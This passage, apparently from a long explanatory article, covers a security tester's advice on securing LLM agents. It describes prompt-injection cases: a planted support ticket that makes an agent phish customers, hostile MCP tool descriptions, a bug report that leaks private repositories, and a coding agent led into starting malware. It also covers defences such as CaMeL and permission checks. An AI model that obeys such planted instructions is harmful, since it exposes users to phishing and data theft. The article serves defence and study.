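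The rule matters most when companies turn their existing internal interfaces into tools, which he says is very common. Suppose a company has a function that takes a customer number and returns that customer's account. Only the support staff's software has ever called it, and that software checks who is logged in, so the function does no checking of its own. Once an agent can call the function, the company has in effect unintentionally put it on the internet, because a stranger who emails the support desk may be able to choose the customer number.

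His best example comes from a test his colleague William Taylor ran in the United States a couple of weeks before the interview. The client had built an agent to answer support emails. For each new email, the software retrieved about ten similar tickets, including some from other customers. The model read them all and either wrote to the customer or passed the problem to a person.

An attacker could submit a ticket that contained instructions for the model and resembled questions other customers were likely to ask, and the company would store it. When a customer later wrote in with a real problem, the software would retrieve the attacker's ticket along with others. The model would follow the attacker's instructions and send the customer a link that supposedly solved the problem. Even a careful person might click this phishing link, because the message would come from the company and answer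 a question they had asked.

Capitella says his team demonstrated this attack. He hasn't named the client or published the test, so outsiders can't check how reliably it worked. But the route is known to work, since EchoLeak also relied on Copilot retrieving an attacker's email when the victim asked about something else.

Third-party tools give attackers another way to put instructions in the prompt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Each server supplies descriptions of its tools, which the application adds to the model's prompt. Whoever writes a description can include instructions in it, and Capitella warns that these can make the model call a tool on an unrelated server. The application also adds whatever the tools return to the prompt.

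An attack can also come through a legitimate server. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes one that the company Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker posted a bug report on a public project. The victim's agent read it, looked through the victim's private projects and described them in a public proposal for a code change.

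In October 2025 this was mostly a future problem for Capitella's larger clients. They had started their projects before MCP caught on, so many had written their own agent software or used an older framework.

### Permission checks that don't depend on the model

Capitella wants ordinary code to check every tool call. The check has to establish who the agent is acting for and whether that person may make this call in this situation. He told Practical AI that an application without such a check can't go into production.

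A check like this would have protected the bookshop in his 2023 experiment from the customer's false dates, because the refund function would have looked up the order itself and refused a refund if the order didn't qualify.

The support desk is harder to protect. Its agent is supposed to email the customer, so a check on who may email whom would let the phishing message through. The company has to keep the attacker's text from shaping the reply. It could limit the agent to the customer's own tickets, but then the agent couldn't use solutions the company had already found for other people.

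### Six ways to limit an agent

For designs that deal with this, Capitella recommends *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025). He liked the paper so much that he spent a weekend writing working code for all six patterns, which he then published.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They ask instead what useful work a restricted agent can do. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

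| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
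| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads outside data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence which information the software looks up |

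Capitella considers the action selector the most secure. For example, a shop's chatbot might have three permitted actions: show the customer's latest order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. When a customer asks where her sofa is, the model chooses "show the latest order", and ordinary software finds the logged-in customer's latest order and displays it. The model doesn't read the order, so text planted there can't affect the model. The software discards any model output that isn't on the list.

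A customer who tries to hijack this chatbot can at worst make it take one of the three actions on its list, all of which the customer could take anyway. But if "issue a refund" were on the list and the refund function didn't check the dates, the bookshop attack would probably still work.

The chatbot is also not much better than a menu. It can't compare two orders, explain a delay or help with a request the developers didn't think of. A chatbot this limited is enough for some businesses, but Capitella sees more promise in code-then-execute, which lets an agent do much more.

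### How CaMeL handles an email

The best-known version of code-then-execute is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. (The podcast's transcript spells it "CAMO".) *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on it, describes CaMeL as combining Willison's dual LLM pattern from 2023 with much older methods for tracking where information goes.

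Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find the returns address for faulty goods in a supplier's latest message and send that address to the warehouse. A planning model reads only this request and writes a short program that fetches the supplier's message, extracts the address and emails it to the warehouse.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the message to a quarantined model, which can read text but has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer under a name, such as "address", and labels it as coming from the supplier's message. The planning model can refer to "address" in its program but never sees the address itself.

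An attacker who has taken over the supplier's account could write a message telling the assistant to search the mailbox for bank codes and forward them. That would have worked on the browser agent Capitella's firm attacked in 2024, which chose its next action after reading each page. Here the program has no step that searches for bank codes, and the message arrives too late to add one. The quarantined model may follow the attacker's instructions, but it can only return a bad answer.

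The labels are for cases where a bad answer could cause a dangerous call. The company might have a policy that email recipients must come from the user or the company's address book. If the user asked the assistant to forward a contract to whichever address the supplier gave, the interpreter would detect that the address came from an outside message and block the email.

Capitella likes that ordinary code does all this tracking and enforcement. He compares it to SELinux, a part of Linux that enforces rules on what programs may do. Writing his own versions of the patterns confirmed what he had felt for a while, that "you don't solve the problem of LLM agent security inside the LLM", and he doesn't consider it an alignment problem.

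The attacker in the example can still make the quarantined model return a false address. The warehouse will then send the faulty goods to a thief, unless a policy keeps outside text out of emails to the warehouse. Such a policy would also stop the assistant from doing what the user asked.

CaMeL also depends on the user being trustworthy. Practical AI's other host, Chris Benson, asked whether an injection could get into the program, and Capitella replied that the model writes the program before any untrusted text arrives. This works for an employee's own assistant, provided the employee doesn't paste in hostile text. In a public chatbot like the bookshop's, the user may be the attacker, so the shop would still need its check on refunds.

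For the support desk, a policy could forbid the agent from putting one customer's text into a reply to another. Capitella's sample code has a similarly strict rule, which stops the program if the quarantined model is about to read text from more than one source. Either rule would block the phishing message, but it would also stop the agent from reusing old tickets, which the client built it to do. Map-reduce might fit better. A separate model call could read each old ticket and return only the number of an approved help article, so a planted ticket could at worst lead the agent to recommend the wrong article.

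### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks such as email, banking and travel. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two successful injections that CaMeL's designers recorded in their own evaluation. One involved a payment directed by a document, a case the designers had excluded from what CaMeL is meant to prevent. In the other, which was hardly an attack, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching test counted the quotation as a successful attack.

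Researchers disagree more about how useful a CaMeL agent is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest for a large gain in security, and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In the tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, a failure rate few companies would accept however secure the assistant was. The paper's own system completed 59. *SecureClaw* promotes a competitor and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, so its figure for CaMeL may be too harsh. But *The LLMbda Calculus*, which also promotes its own system, found that CaMeL's usefulness collapsed when its policies were on.

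Turning the policies off isn't a good solution. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. It also describes a failure in a task where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, using any of the tools. The plan was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it let an attacker control the agent through the file.

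Somebody therefore has to write good policies, which is difficult. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with ordinary policies and never in its strictest mode. However, it notes that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). The overhead is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to these agents, and the protection added 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent used in total. An extra layer of checking raised that to 6.57 times, and researchers could still fool it by tampering with the images on the screen.

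These are all research tests, and it is unclear how many companies use CaMeL in real products. Capitella's advice doesn't depend on CaMeL, since a company can add permission checks and a fixed list of actions without adopting the whole system.

### The 2026 talks

In the abstract for his BSidesLuxembourg talk, *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once*, Capitella says that applications have become long chains of model calls and tools. He argues that developers should therefore place guardrails selectively, based on how the application moves data and enforces permissions, and on which risks matter for its purpose. He expects guardrails in the prompt to fail against determined attackers, and wants controls in the application to back them up.

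Suppose one model summarises emails, and another later uses the stored summaries to update customers' accounts. A filter on the emails may miss an injection, which the first model then copies into its summary. The second model receives it from the company's own database, where a developer may not think to check for attacks. Capitella wants testers to follow data through such chains to see what happens when an application reuses a model's output.

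He was due to present *Effort is All You Need* with Thomas Cross at the OWASP conference in Vienna the following month. In their abstract, they argue for testing the whole application for harms such as stolen data or a user getting around permissions, instead of testing the model alone to see what offensive things it will write. The title refers to the effort an attacker needs to get past the guardrails. Capitella had been trying to measure that effort with Spikee since 2025.

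### What he shared with Brauchler and Willison

Capitella was one of several people making this case, and he didn't invent the designs he recommends. David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group gave a talk called *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* at the Black Hat USA conference in 2025, two months before Capitella's second podcast interview. Brauchler argued that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text it reads.

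Brauchler's example is an assistant that can check the weather and buy products. The user asks for a forecast, and the weather service replies that it is sunny and that the assistant should buy a hundred copies of a book. Brauchler would take away the purchasing tool whenever untrusted text enters the prompt, or have a separate model without that tool read the forecast. He also tells designers to imagine that an attacker has replaced every model in the system and work out what damage the attacker could do. This advice is very close to Capitella's rule about tools. Both testers also describe serious flaws in systems they can't name. Brauchler's slides include cases of administrator passwords leaking through retrieval and attackers running their own code.

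At the same conference, Lynch (2025), speaking for NVIDIA's AI red team, similarly warned in *From Prompts to Pwns* that developers should assume an attacker may control the model, and should be very careful about which tools the model can reach.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is easier to remember. An agent is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, and Willison says outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. He objects to MCP because it encourages users to combine tools freely and leaves them to notice when their combination has all three capabilities.

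The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. In Capitella's support-desk case, the attacker can harm the customer by sending a phishing link, without stealing any data. Capitella's rule covers this case better because it requires developers to ask what an attacker could do with each tool.

They also differ over filters. Willison says a detector that catches 99% of attacks gets "a failing grade" in application security. Capitella agrees that attackers will get past it, but still wants to use it as an alarm. Willison's harsher view seems closer to the truth when the attack comes in a stranger's email, because there is no account to suspend.

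### Have the big breaches come?

In the October 2025 interview, Capitella warned that if people didn't start taking the risks of agents seriously, "we are going to see real world big breaches". Most of the evidence since then is of flaws that attackers could have used. RunAs Radio's *Securing AI Agents with Niall Merrigan* (2026), recorded in February, mentions several well-publicised vulnerabilities in agents. One, in products from the business software company ServiceNow, could give attackers privileges they shouldn't have. SearchLeak and that year's attacks on AI browsers also came from security researchers.

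In August, Willison (2026) discussed an attack that got Anthropic's Claude, working as a coding agent, to start malware. An automatic safety check allowed the malware to start, but when Claude detected the problem and tried to clean up, the same check blocked the cleanup command. Like the researcher who described the case, Willison thought that agents at risk of attack are safe only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. He later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude hadn't followed malicious instructions from a website.

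Capitella's warning hasn't clearly come true, but it is hard to call it wrong. He gave no date, didn't say how big a breach would have to be, and made the prediction conditional on people ignoring the risk. He also told Practical AI that his team rarely sees real attacks because it mostly tests systems before release and does no incident response. He added that some breaches are discovered only five years later.
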